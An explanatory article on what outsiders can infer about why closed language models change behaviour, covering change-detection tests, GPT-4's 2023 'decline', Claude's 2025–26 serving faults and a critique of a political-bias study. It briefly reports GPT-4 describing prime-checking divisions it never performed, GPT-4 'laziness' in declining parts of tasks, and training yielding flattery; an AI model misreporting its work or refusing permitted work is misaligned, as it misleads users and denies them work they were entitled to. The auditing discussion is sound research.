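# Explaining why a closed AI model's behaviour changed: what can and cannot be inferred from outside

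## What can change in a closed model, and what an outsider can see

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it has received. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to models whose weights (the numbers set during training) and training details they do not publish. Outsiders can often do little more with such a closed model than send it questions and read its answers. A behavioural change occurs when the model begins to give systematically different answers to the same questions, sometimes because a new version has replaced an old one, and sometimes without any announcement from the company.

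The answer a user reads depends on several parts that the developer builds at different times. A change in any of them can alter the answer.

### The parts that produce an answer

Pretraining comes first and takes the most computation. The model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, after the developer has chosen which ones to keep (data filtering). If a new version was trained on different documents, a user may find that it covers more recent events, gets a fact wrong that its predecessor got right, or says oddly little about some subject. Such a gap need not reflect a decision by the developer. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which Western models avoided topics that China prohibits when asked in Simplified Chinese, but not in Traditional Chinese. They take this as a sign that censorship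 of the source texts had passed into the models.

The architecture is the design of the network, including its size, its layers and the amount of text it can take in at once. An outsider would mostly see the effects of a new architecture in the model's speed, price and general ability. But a gain in ability from a larger network looks much like a gain from better data.

Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains it on example prompts with the answers it should give. Changing these examples tends to show in format, tone, stock phrases and readiness to refuse. Even a narrow set of examples can change behaviour substantially. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026, *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, on bad medical advice.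 The share of urgent cases in which it recommended immediate care fell from 29.0 to 10.8 per cent.

Preference training steers the model towards answers that people prefer, or that another model predicts they would prefer. Other reinforcement learning trains the model to increase a score, or reward signal, based on something else, such as whether its code passes tests. Because nobody writes the target answers at this stage, training can produce habits that nobody chose. Users might see longer answers, more hedging, more praise, or overuse of one word.

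The system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider places before the user's message. The provider can change it overnight without retraining the model, and the change can affect the model's tone, the topics it avoids or the topics it keeps raising. In three incidents in 2025, a modified system prompt reached users of Grok on the platform X. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a new line in the system prompt of the company's coding product that capped final answers at 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but performance later fell by 3 per cent on one test in a broader set.

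The same document describes two other changes in the software around the model. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and users reported that the product felt less intelligent. A bug also kept deleting the record of the model's earlier reasoning, which made it seem forgetful. Anthropic said neither change affected the API (the interface through which other companies' programs send requests). Each change affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like one broad and inconsistent decline.

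An output filter is a separate component that blocks or alters answers after the model has produced them. Users typically see an error message or a fixed sentence instead of the answer. The filter may differ depending on how people access the same developer's models. Noels and colleagues point out that people who use Google's Gemini through its app have no control over the safety settings, while API users can switch most of them off.

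The last thing that can change is the serving system, the hardware and software that run the trained model and route requests to it. Faults here tend to look erratic. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces Thai and Chinese characters in English answers to a misconfigured server. A provider may also store the weights at lower numerical precision (quantization) to save money, which could slightly lower quality on everything.

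### What an outsider has to go on

An outsider's basic evidence is a sample of the model's answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of AI auditing, treats this "black-box" access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives evidence about the actual system and lets the auditor choose new questions. But each answer is one random draw from a distribution of possible answers, so a few screenshots from before and after an update establish very little. Every part described above also contributes to each answer.

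Some providers also return log-probabilities. Before a model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the provider can return the logarithms of the highest few with the answer. These reveal shifts that are hard to see in the text, because a word whose probability drops from 90 to 70 per cent will still appear most of the time. Chauvin and colleagues found log-probabilities on only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models (an endpoint is one model at one provider's address). The log-probabilities cover only the 5 to 20 most probable tokens, fluctuate between identical requests, and do not show how the model arrived at them.

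Version names are a third source, but they are less reliable than they appear. Many providers offer endpoints pinned to a named version, which implies that the model stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, where users might expect more stability, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the version name does change, data, architecture and post-training may all have changed together, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell which one altered the model's behaviour.

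That leaves the developer's own statements, which are often the only source of information about training. The developer decides what to disclose, and outsiders can seldom check it. When Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Developers themselves do not always know the cause. In the 2026 episode, Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problems users complained about, and it took more than a week to find and confirm the bug that deleted earlier reasoning.

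### Four questions inside "why did it change?"

The everyday question runs together four separate ones:

1. Did the distribution of outputs change?
2. Which feature of the prompt triggers the new behaviour?
3. What happens inside the model when it does?
4. Which training decision caused it?

A statistical test can determine whether a model's output distribution has changed. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token, and repeat this at two different times. They average each candidate token's log-probability over the requests at each time, then average the absolute differences between the two times across all tokens. To judge whether the result is large, they shuffle the requests between the two groups many times and count how often the difference is at least as big. In tests on open models, the method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Monitoring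 an endpoint hourly would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

Changes can also be detected from sampled text, without log-probabilities. *You've Changed* (2025) applies a standard two-sample test to text collected on different dates. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely. The probability of token i is proportional to exp(zᵢ/τ), where zᵢ is the model's score for the token and τ, the temperature, sets how random the sampling is. As τ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token. At low temperature, a small change in the weights therefore has no visible effect if one token is clearly ahead, but if two are nearly tied, even a very small change can shift the output towards one of them, and a few dozen samples are enough to detect the shift.

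A positive result does not show which prompts the change affects, because neither the letter "x" nor a near-tie has anything to do with politics, medicine or flattery. It also does not show what caused the change. Chauvin and colleagues state that their method does not distinguish infrastructure changes from model updates.

To find the trigger, a researcher compares prompts that differ in one feature. Ciaperoni and colleagues did this on an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, using only its text output as if it were closed. They added the clause "but it's probably something serious" to 93 descriptions of urgent medical situations. In the original model, the clause raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations by 2.2 to 17.2 percentage points (95 per cent interval). In a version fine-tuned on bad medical advice, it made almost no difference. But the clause also had no significant effect in a placebo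 version, fine-tuned in the same way on unrelated creative writing, so the comparison does not show that the bad advice in particular made the model less responsive to alarming language.

They had found a feature of the prompt to which the model no longer responded, but the natural guess about what in the training caused this had no support. The evidence is also too thin to rule that guess out, since the difference between the two fine-tuned models could lie anywhere from −12.9 to 7.5 points. The fall in the overall rate, however, is clearly tied to the medical data. Without the clause, the rate was 46.2 per cent in the original, 48.4 in the placebo and 2.2 after the bad advice.

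A list of triggering prompts does not show what changed in a model's internal representations, the patterns of activity that stand for a topic or concept. The model may have started to detect that a prompt touches on bias, or it may now represent the group in question differently, and the same list can fit both explanations. Access to the weights helps but does not guarantee an answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that several internal explanations often fit the observed data equally well but diverge on new data.

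The mechanism behind a change and the training decision that led to it can't be inferred from each other. Ciaperoni and colleagues repeated their bad-advice training on four open models. They located the change in the third-to-last layer of the smallest model, but in layer 13 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. They had caused the change themselves and still had to look for the mechanism in each model separately. A closed model's behaviour may also change without any training decision, as happened with Claude Code in 2026.

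### Observational equivalence

Two causes are observationally equivalent when they predict the same observed outputs. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises this for safety testing, defining two hypotheses about a model as equivalent under a given set of tests if they assign the same probability to every result those tests could produce. A new test may distinguish them, but however many tests a model passes, more than one equivalent hypothesis may remain.

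Suppose a model used to describe a certain politician and now replies that it has no information to offer. An outsider cannot tell why from one question and one reply, because several changes could produce the same answer. The new pretraining data may contain too little about the politician for the model to describe them, post-training may have taught the model to decline, the system prompt may forbid the subject, or an output filter may replace the real answer with a prepared sentence.

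Further questions can rule out some explanations. Noels and colleagues sort refusals into error messages, canned replies (the same wording in response to different prompts) and generated replies, which vary. They assume that errors and canned replies come from a filter and that generated replies come from fine-tuning. This is a sensible first guess, but a system prompt or post-training can also produce canned replies. Asking the same question through an API that adds no system prompt would test whether the system prompt is responsible. An indirect question, such as who held the politician's office in a given year, would rule out ignorance if the model names the person. If it doesn't, the model may be ignorant or may have learned to feign ignorance. Even if it is ignorant, its answers may be the same whether the developer filtered out the relevant documents or never collected them. Noels and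 colleagues use the word "censorship" without implying intent, because they often cannot assess intent from outside.

### Explaining the change itself

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that even for a researcher with access to both versions of a model, explaining each one separately and comparing the results is not enough to explain the change. In their medical experiment on the small Qwen model, they scored how much each word of a prompt contributed to the answer. In the fine-tuned model "headache" scored highest, but that alone does not show whether the original model relied on it just as much. Subtracting the original's scores showed that reliance on "mild" had grown the most. This comparison is better, but it is still only a correlation. The two sets of scores may differ because of how the researcher measured them, or because any further training would have shifted them, and neither set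 contains information about what the developer did.

One proposal is to explain the change itself. Let B be a measured behaviour, such as the rate of urgent-care recommendations. A behavioural shift has occurred when B differs between the old and new versions by more than a threshold chosen in advance. An explanation must then draw on the old version, the new version and the intervention that turned one into the other. The proposal sets ten standards for a good explanation, D1 to D10. In the table, a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training.

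| Standard | What it requires | What remains without internals |
|---|---|---|
| D1 Aligned measurement | The same prompts, settings and measures for both versions | Achievable |
| D2 Localisation | The layer or component where the change sits | Only the kinds of input and context affected |
| D3 Contrastive relevance | Differences that accompany the shift, not ones that appear where behaviour stayed stable | Achievable, more coarsely |
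| D4 Robustness | The same explanation under paraphrase and repetition | Achievable |
| D5 Specificity | A control that separates this intervention from general drift | Requires a matched placebo model |
| D6 Causal verifiability | A claim that an experiment could refute | Experiments on prompts and context only |
| D7 Operability | A lever that reverses the shift with little side effect | External levers, such as system prompts and filters |
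| D8 Onset | The point in training where the explanatory factor first appears | Requires intermediate checkpoints |
| D9 Traceability | Links from each claim to data, prompts and settings | Partial: prompts, outputs and logs, but no training data |
| D10 Calibrated claims | Plain wording that keeps correlation apart from causal evidence | Achievable |

With full access, the standards can support a fairly strong account. In the small Qwen model, Ciaperoni and colleagues found the largest difference between the original and fine-tuned versions at the third-to-last layer. When they copied the original model's activity at that layer into the fine-tuned model as it wrote, urgent-care recommendations rose from 10.8 to 22.6 per cent. Copying in the other direction lowered the original model's rate from 29.0 to 10.8 per cent. A placebo model trained on correct medical advice showed no significant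 change from the original. However, restoring the original activity left about a third of the drop in place, and the researchers did not examine intermediate checkpoints, so D8 remains unresolved even in this demonstration.

An outsider studying a closed model is much worse off. D1 is possible only while the developer still offers the old version. After that, the new version can be compared only with answers that someone saved from the old one. The loss of D5 is probably the most serious. The placebo models separated the effect of the bad medical advice from the effect of fine-tuning in general, and nobody outside the company can rerun a closed model's training with one component replaced. Some researchers run the missing control on an open model instead, but they then have to argue that the two models are alike in the relevant respect.

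## GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude in 2025: apparent decline without a known change in ability

By the summer of 2023, many regular users of ChatGPT believed GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had become worse since its release in March. OpenAI denied degrading it. Outsiders could check this more directly than usual because OpenAI still offered the March and June versions of the model through its API, and anyone could send both the same questions.

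Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the two versions on four tasks: judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime, responding to 100 sensitive questions that the model was not supposed to answer directly, solving 50 easy programming problems from the practice site LeetCode, and solving 467 visual puzzles presented as number grids. Between March and June, GPT-4 improved slightly on the puzzles, and the share of sensitive questions it answered fell from 21 to 5 per cent. But its accuracy on the prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, and the share of its programs that LeetCode accepted fell from 52 to 10 per cent. The older model, GPT-3.5, improved on the prime numbers, where its accuracy rose from 7.4 to 86.8 per cent.

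News outlets asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

### Prime numbers and runnable code

All 500 numbers in the test were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that such a test cannot distinguish a model that checks numbers from one that always gives the same answer. Suppose a model answers "prime" with probability p, whatever the number. Its accuracy on an equal mix of primes and composites is p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is one half for any p, but its accuracy on primes alone is p. A drop in p could therefore lower the score on the all-prime test from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, even if the model could never identify primes.

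To test this, they ran the models on 500 composite numbers. Each was the product of two primes above 30, so checking the last digit would not help. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. The March version's written reasoning also mostly described steps it had not carried out. For 19,997, it listed the primes it needed to try as divisors, up to 139, and then said that none of them worked, without doing any of the divisions.

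So GPT-4 could hardly tell which of these numbers were prime to begin with, and its score fell because its default answer changed. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the default may have changed because fine-tuning exposed one version to more questions about primes and the other to more about composites, but nobody outside OpenAI could check this. They also argue that abilities should stay largely the same between updates, because developers fine-tune regularly but don't repeat pretraining. This is reasonable background, but it assumes that OpenAI did the same in those three months. *ChatLog* (2023), a dataset of ChatGPT's answers to the same questions at daily and monthly intervals, explicitly does not address causes.

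In the revised version of their paper, Chen and colleagues added composite numbers to the test. GPT-4's accuracy was 84 per cent in March and 51 per cent in June. A model that always gave the same answer would score about as well as GPT-4 did in June, but not as well as it did in March, which seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's result. The choice of composites may explain this, because a model that can recognise even numbers and multiples of five would do fairly well on ordinary composites and still fail on products of two large primes.

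The programming result depended on formatting. Chen and colleagues asked for "the code only", and the June version put its code between rows of backquotes, which chat programs use to display code neatly. LeetCode's automatic judge rejected anything that contained them. When the researchers removed the extra text in the revised paper, GPT-4's score rose from 52 per cent in March to 70 in June instead of falling. That is 26 and then 35 correct programs out of 50, so some of the improvement could be chance.

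The main finding left in the revised paper is a change in how GPT-4 responded to instructions. The clearest case is a new task that asked how many "happy" numbers a range contains (a number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits ends at 1). Without a request to reason step by step, the March and June versions scored 27.0 and 32.0 per cent. With the request, the March version scored 83.6 per cent, but the June version scored only 35.2 per cent and usually answered that there was exactly one. The June version had also stopped reasoning on the prime number task, where the average answer shrank from 821 characters to about 4, a pattern that Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced.

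Other evidence for worse instruction-following is less convincing. The share of answers that obeyed an instruction to reply yes or no in square brackets fell from 99.5 to 0.5 per cent, but the June version still used the brackets and differed only in capitalising the first letter. Compliance with three simple formatting instructions changed by no more than 4 points, while compliance with some combinations of two instructions fell by 9 and 24 points. Strict formats could also make GPT-4 look better over time. In a program that used it to search Wikipedia, its score rose from 1.2 to 37.8 per cent, at least partly because the March version often found the answer but wrote it in a form the program could not read.

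In a presentation that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same capability from the model. Whether the model had lost an ability or only changed its default behaviour may not have mattered much to someone whose software had stopped working, but it matters a lot for explaining the change. A change in default behaviour would lead a researcher to examine post-training, whereas a lost ability might point to a smaller or compressed model.

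### The winter-break hypothesis

In December 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, saying it simplified its answers, declined parts of tasks, or told them to do the work themselves. According to CIO Dive, OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since November 11 and had not intended any such change. It added that even training runs on the same datasets can produce models with noticeably different personalities and refusal habits. If that is right, even a complete list of the training data might not explain a particular habit.

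OpenAI's statement left a few possibilities. The November version might have been lazy from the start, users might have been noticing limits that were always there, or something other than the weights might have changed, such as the date, which many providers insert into the system prompt. Some users guessed that the December date led GPT-4 to imitate people who slow down before the holidays.

Rob Lynch, who worked at a legal data company, tested this on GPT-4 Turbo. He sent the same programming task through the API with two system prompts, one giving the month as May and the other as December, and collected 477 answers to each. He reported average lengths of 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5 per cent, with a p-value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ on a t-test (a standard test of whether two averages differ).

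The result did not hold up well. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Ian Arawjo, a Harvard researcher, objected that answer lengths do not follow the bell curve the t-test assumes, and that he found no difference with a more suitable test. The bell curve objection is not very strong, since a t-test is still reliable on quite skewed data in samples of 477. The failure to reproduce the effect is stronger evidence, and other users could not reproduce it either. Zaharia told CIO Dive that training text written in December might be less detailed, but that the difference was small enough to be chance.

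Even a solid difference between May and December would have been weak evidence for winter habits, because almost any two dates may produce a difference. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models every date in 2024 and changed nothing else. Accuracy on the best and worst dates differed by an average of 2.5 points on multiple-choice questions and 7.75 points on mathematics problems. Scores showed no consistent trend over the year, and a given date moved two models' scores in the same direction 51 per cent of the time, about as often as expected by chance. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) found that a median of 6.6 per cent of test items switched between right and wrong from one ordinary date to another, while overall accuracy moved only about 2 points because the switches mostly cancelled out. Both studies tested other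 models, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured scores, not length, so a seasonal effect on the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers remains possible, but Lynch would have needed to test the other ten months as well to show one.

The date also matters when comparing a closed model with itself a week later. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested one dated version of GPT-5.1 on seven consecutive days and saw scores vary by up to 4 points on a set of hard science questions, although two runs on the same day always gave identical scores. They attribute this to the date that OpenAI inserts, but they could not set that date themselves, so some other daily change in the serving system could have produced the same pattern. Traffic could be the cause, since a provider may process more requests together at busy times. Zahran and colleagues found that changing the number of requests per batch changes about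 as many answers as moving the date by one day. These effects could explain a difference of a few points, but they are much too small and irregular to explain a fall from 98 to 2 per cent.

Fortune (2024) reported in February that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said ChatGPT should now be much less lazy. His statement is evidence that the company thought it had something to fix, but it does not support the winter explanation.

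### Claude's faults in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 users began to report that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Some suspected that the company was saving money at busy times. In a post-mortem published on September 17, Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and described three faults in the serving system.

| Fault | Dates | Models | Published share of requests |
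|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers configured for very long inputs | From August 5; fix deployed September 4 | Sonnet 4 | 0.8 per cent at first, 16 per cent in the worst hour |
| Servers gave high probability to tokens that hardly ever fit the context | August 25 to September 2 | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | None |
| The most probable token sometimes dropped out of the choice | From August 25 or 26; rolled back September 4 and 12 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | None |

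The last of these had a cause that a user would be unlikely to guess. Two steps in the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could give different results for which token was most probable. Engineers had worked around a symptom of this in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed what they took to be the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug in the software that compiles the model's code for Google's chips. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated operations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

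The routing fault explains much of the disagreement among users. It affected few requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers made it much more common. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", so someone whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to stay on it for the rest of the conversation. A colleague asking the same question could see nothing unusual.

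A careful outsider would have struggled to detect the fault in its first weeks. If each request independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of going wrong, a user sending 100 requests would have had about a 45 per cent chance of never encountering the fault. At 16 per cent, a user sending 20 requests would have had about a 97 per cent chance of encountering it at least once, but might have mistaken it for an ordinary bad answer. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

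Comparing platforms might have helped identify the cause. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude, and misrouted requests peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. If the same model answers well through one company and badly through another, the weights are an unlikely cause.

Anthropic disclosed more as it investigated. On September 9 its status page listed two resolved bugs, the first affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests (recorded in Willison, 2025). Three days later, an update to *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025) added Opus 3 to the affected models. The 16 per cent figure came with the full post-mortem. Anyone who relied on the first statement would have underestimated the problem.

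The Claude Code episode of 2026 had similar symptoms, but the problems arose in a different place. The lower default for reasoning ran from March 4 to April 7, the bug that deleted earlier reasoning from March 26 to April 10, and the instruction on length from April 16 to 20. By then, Fortune (2026) reported, a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and users said they felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses. The deletion bug probably also explained a separate complaint that users were using up their allowances too fast. Two unrelated internal experiments had helped to hide the bug from the engineers.

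These changes did not reach the API, so an outsider who tested the API would have found nothing wrong. Together with the complaints, that result would have suggested that the problem was in the software around the model. The suspicion that Anthropic had knowingly traded quality for something else was partly right. In internal tests, Anthropic had found slightly lower intelligence at the reduced setting, and it accepted this in return for much shorter waits. It put a notice in the product and reversed the decision after users objected.

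### Model equality testing

All these disputes began with people's impressions of a few answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposed a formal test of whether two sources of text have the same output distribution, using only the text of the answers. An auditor picks 20 to 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from both the endpoint in question and a reference, such as the published weights of an open model.

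The test then needs a distance between the two samples. For two answers to the same prompt, let k be the number of positions at which they have the same token. If y and y′ are answers from the reference P, and z and z′ are answers from the endpoint Q, the distance, known as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)],

where E stands for the average over random draws. The first two terms measure how similar answers are within each source, and the last measures similarity between the sources. If the two distributions are the same, the terms cancel. A real sample rarely gives exactly zero, so the auditor judges the distance by reshuffling the answers, as Chauvin and colleagues do with log-probabilities.

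In simulations with open models, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions with a median power of 77.4 per cent, meaning that it caught the typical alteration about three times in four. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test was much weaker against a mild reduction in numerical precision. In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as that model differed from GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model.

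Like the log-probability method, this test cannot identify the cause of a change. Compression, watermarking, fine-tuning and substituting another model can all produce the same rejection. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and detected the change in how it continued Wikipedia articles. A difference in answers on some topic therefore does not imply that the new training concerned that topic. Providers' statements were little help in the audit. Together.ai disclosed that it compressed models, yet its endpoints passed every test (Liang is a co-founder of the company, which the paper declares). Perplexity's answers looked less varied than the reference, which could result from a different sampling setting or a change in the model.

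A difference also does not imply lower quality. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. Two endpoints can be far apart because they fail the same task in different ways.

The test detects intermittent faults less easily than permanent ones. The MMD is a squared distance between averages, so if a share ε of requests reaches a faulty server, the MMD is ε² times what it would be if every request did. At the 0.8 per cent share of August 2025, this factor is 0.000064, and even at 16 per cent it is only about 0.026. An auditor who sampled Sonnet 4 every day that month could have missed the fault.

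A closed model has no published weights, so an auditor has to compare its current answers with an earlier sample from the same endpoint. The auditor can keep the prompts and settings the same, but if the provider inserts the current date, the two samples come from different prompts. With enough answers, a statistical test could then detect a difference even if the model hasn't changed.

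## Political answers in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4: an attempt to separate training data from filtering

Tests of this kind detect a change without identifying its cause. In *Is ChatGPT conservative or liberal?*, Walker and Timoneda (2025) used only the models' answers to try to determine how much of the political bias in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from the training data and how much from OpenAI's later efforts to control the output. Earlier research on bias, including work on racial and religious stereotypes, had mostly left that question open.

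Their method treats a language as a stand-in for a society. People in Poland write nearly all Polish text, people in Sweden write nearly all Swedish text, and views on abortion differ between the two countries. Notes from Poland's *ChatGPT more conservative in Polish, finds academic study* (2025) cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 36 per cent of Poles and 4 per cent of Swedes said abortion should be illegal. If a model is more liberal in Swedish than in Polish, its training data is an obvious explanation.

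### Unfinished sentences in five languages

Walker and Timoneda sent each model the start of a sentence through OpenAI's API and let it write the rest. The prompts were "A woman who has an abortion is", in Polish, Swedish and English, and "The independence of Catalonia will be", in Catalan and Spanish. Support for independence is around 50 per cent in Catalonia but below 15 per cent in Spain as a whole. They collected 500 answers from each model in each language, restarting the model each time, which gave 3,000 answers on abortion and 2,000 on Catalonia.

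Two people then coded the answers by hand. They counted an answer on abortion as liberal if it took the pro-choice side, for example by calling the woman "in charge of her own body", and as not liberal if it was hostile to abortion ("guilty of murder") or neutral ("more than twice as likely to visit a doctor"). On Catalonia, they marked each answer as against independence or not, so neutral answers were grouped with favourable ones. Walker recoded a tenth of the abortion answers, and the agreement was 0.91.

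They analysed the codes with a multilevel model, a regression that estimates an overall effect for each language and lets that effect differ between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It models the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a liberal answer.

The paper attributes differences between languages within one model to bias from the training data, and differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in one language to bias from filtering. The second inference relies on the paper's claim that OpenAI heavily filtered GPT-4 but did not filter the completion interface to GPT-3.5. The paper uses "filtering" for both output filters and reinforcement learning, although only reinforcement learning changes the model itself.

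### The comparison as a sum

Both models were more liberal in Swedish than in Polish, and GPT-4 was more liberal than GPT-3.5 in all three languages.

| Language | GPT-3.5: liberal answers out of 500 | GPT-4: liberal answers out of 500 | GPT-3.5: reported probability | GPT-4: reported probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 109 | 161 | 0.434 | 0.566 |
| Swedish | 147 | 213 | 0.534 | 0.670 |
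| English | 129 | 448 | 0.490 | 0.959 |

The reported probabilities do not match the counts, seemingly because they leave out the regression's intercept. For Swedish in GPT-3.5, the count is 147 out of 500, or 0.294, but the reported probability is 0.534. The coefficients in the preprint, Walker and Timoneda (2024), *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models through linguistic variation*, are 0.424 and −0.287 for this case, which add up to log-odds of 0.137 and a probability of 0.534. Adding the intercept of −1.011 gives log-odds of −0.874 and a probability of 0.294, which matches the count. The other cells follow the same pattern. Including the intercept changes the sizes of the differences but not the direction of any of them.

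The comparison can be written as a simple sum. Let p(L, V) be the probability of a liberal answer in language L from version V:

p(L, V) = μ + α(L) + β(V) + γ(L, V).

The baseline μ is Polish in GPT-3.5. The language effect α is the difference between another language and Polish in GPT-3.5. The version effect β is the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in Polish, and the interaction γ is the change in the other language minus the change in Polish.

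| Quantity | From the reported probabilities | From the counts |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish minus Polish in GPT-3.5 | 0.100 | 0.076 |
| Swedish minus Polish in GPT-4 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Shift between versions in Polish | 0.132 | 0.104 |
| Shift between versions in Swedish | 0.136 | 0.132 |
| Shift between versions in English | 0.469 | 0.638 |

The interaction for Swedish is 0.004 on the reported figures, so the gap between Swedish and Polish looks almost unchanged. On the counts it is 0.028, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.05 to 0.11 if the answers are independent draws, so the gap may have narrowed by as much as 5 percentage points, stayed the same or widened by as much as 11. The interaction for English is 0.337 on the reported figures and 0.534 on the counts, which is far too large to be due to chance.

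Whether the gap between Spanish and Catalan answers looks stable also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or odds. In Spanish, 169 of GPT-3.5's answers and 84 of GPT-4's opposed Catalan independence, compared with 64 and 14 in Catalan. The gap narrowed from 21 percentage points for GPT-3.5 to 14 for GPT-4. But the odds of an answer opposing independence were 3.5 times as high in Spanish as in Catalan for GPT-3.5, and 7 times as high for GPT-4.

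The sum has six unknowns for the six abortion probabilities, so it fits any result. It measures how much the answers differ by language, by version and by the combination of the two. None of its terms represents training data or filtering, so estimating their effects requires assumptions about what differed between the languages and between the versions.

### From a version effect to a filtering effect

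Walker and Timoneda write that the difference between versions on abortion "can only be attributed to OpenAI's filtering methods". For any one language, though, the shift has more possible parts:

shift = data + size and architecture + SFT + preference training + output filter + interface.

The experiment measures the combined effect of filtering, training data, model size, supervised fine-tuning and interface. Attributing the whole effect to filtering, in the paper's sense, requires assuming that the other four factors contributed nothing.

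Their own description of the models makes this hard to accept. They say that GPT-3.5's training data ends in September 2021 and GPT-4's in April 2023, and that OpenAI also licensed data from other companies for GPT-4. They put GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters (weights) and GPT-4 at 1.76 trillion, a figure they take from secondary sources.

Evidence from open models is mixed on whether size affects political answers. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, which covers seven open models in 14 languages, finds that larger models consistently shift towards the libertarian left. But *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) finds no large effect of size among open models trained to follow instructions.

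The interface could matter because the prompts were fragments. A completion interface continues the text, but a chat model receives the fragment as a user's message and may respond as an assistant facing a sensitive question. A model behind an unfiltered interface may also still have had post-training. *Only a Little to the Left* classes GPT-3.5 Turbo, a close relative of the model in the experiment, as instruction-trained and finds a large political bias in it, while models with only pretraining cluster around the centre. That suggests some of GPT-3.5's leanings also came from post-training, although a model with only pretraining would also average out near the centre if it answered the questionnaire erratically.

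English-centred post-training would explain the pattern in the table well. If most of the example answers and human judgements were in English, training would change the English answers most, and the effect would carry over only partly to Polish and Swedish. Walker and Timoneda expected this because they understood that OpenAI had concentrated its efforts on English.

A changed data mix could also affect English most. In June 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, and a great deal of English writing on the subject followed. If the April 2023 date applies to the GPT-4 version tested, its training data could include that writing, while GPT-3.5's could not. Licensed English publications might have shifted the balance further. Still, it is hard to see how data alone could produce 448 liberal answers out of 500, because Americans kept disagreeing about abortion and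 a model that imitates a mixed body of text should give mixed completions. Post-training is probably the larger cause in English, but the experiment does not isolate it, so this judgement rests on how such models usually behave. There is much less reason to prefer that explanation for the smaller shifts in Polish and Swedish.

Greater neutrality could also explain the results on Catalonia, which Walker and Timoneda attribute to a pro-independence bias in GPT-4. They found that fewer of its answers opposed independence, but they counted neutral answers as not opposed. GPT-4 stopped calling independence illegal or a catastrophe, and its hostile answers in Spanish mostly said that the decision belonged to the Spanish government alone.

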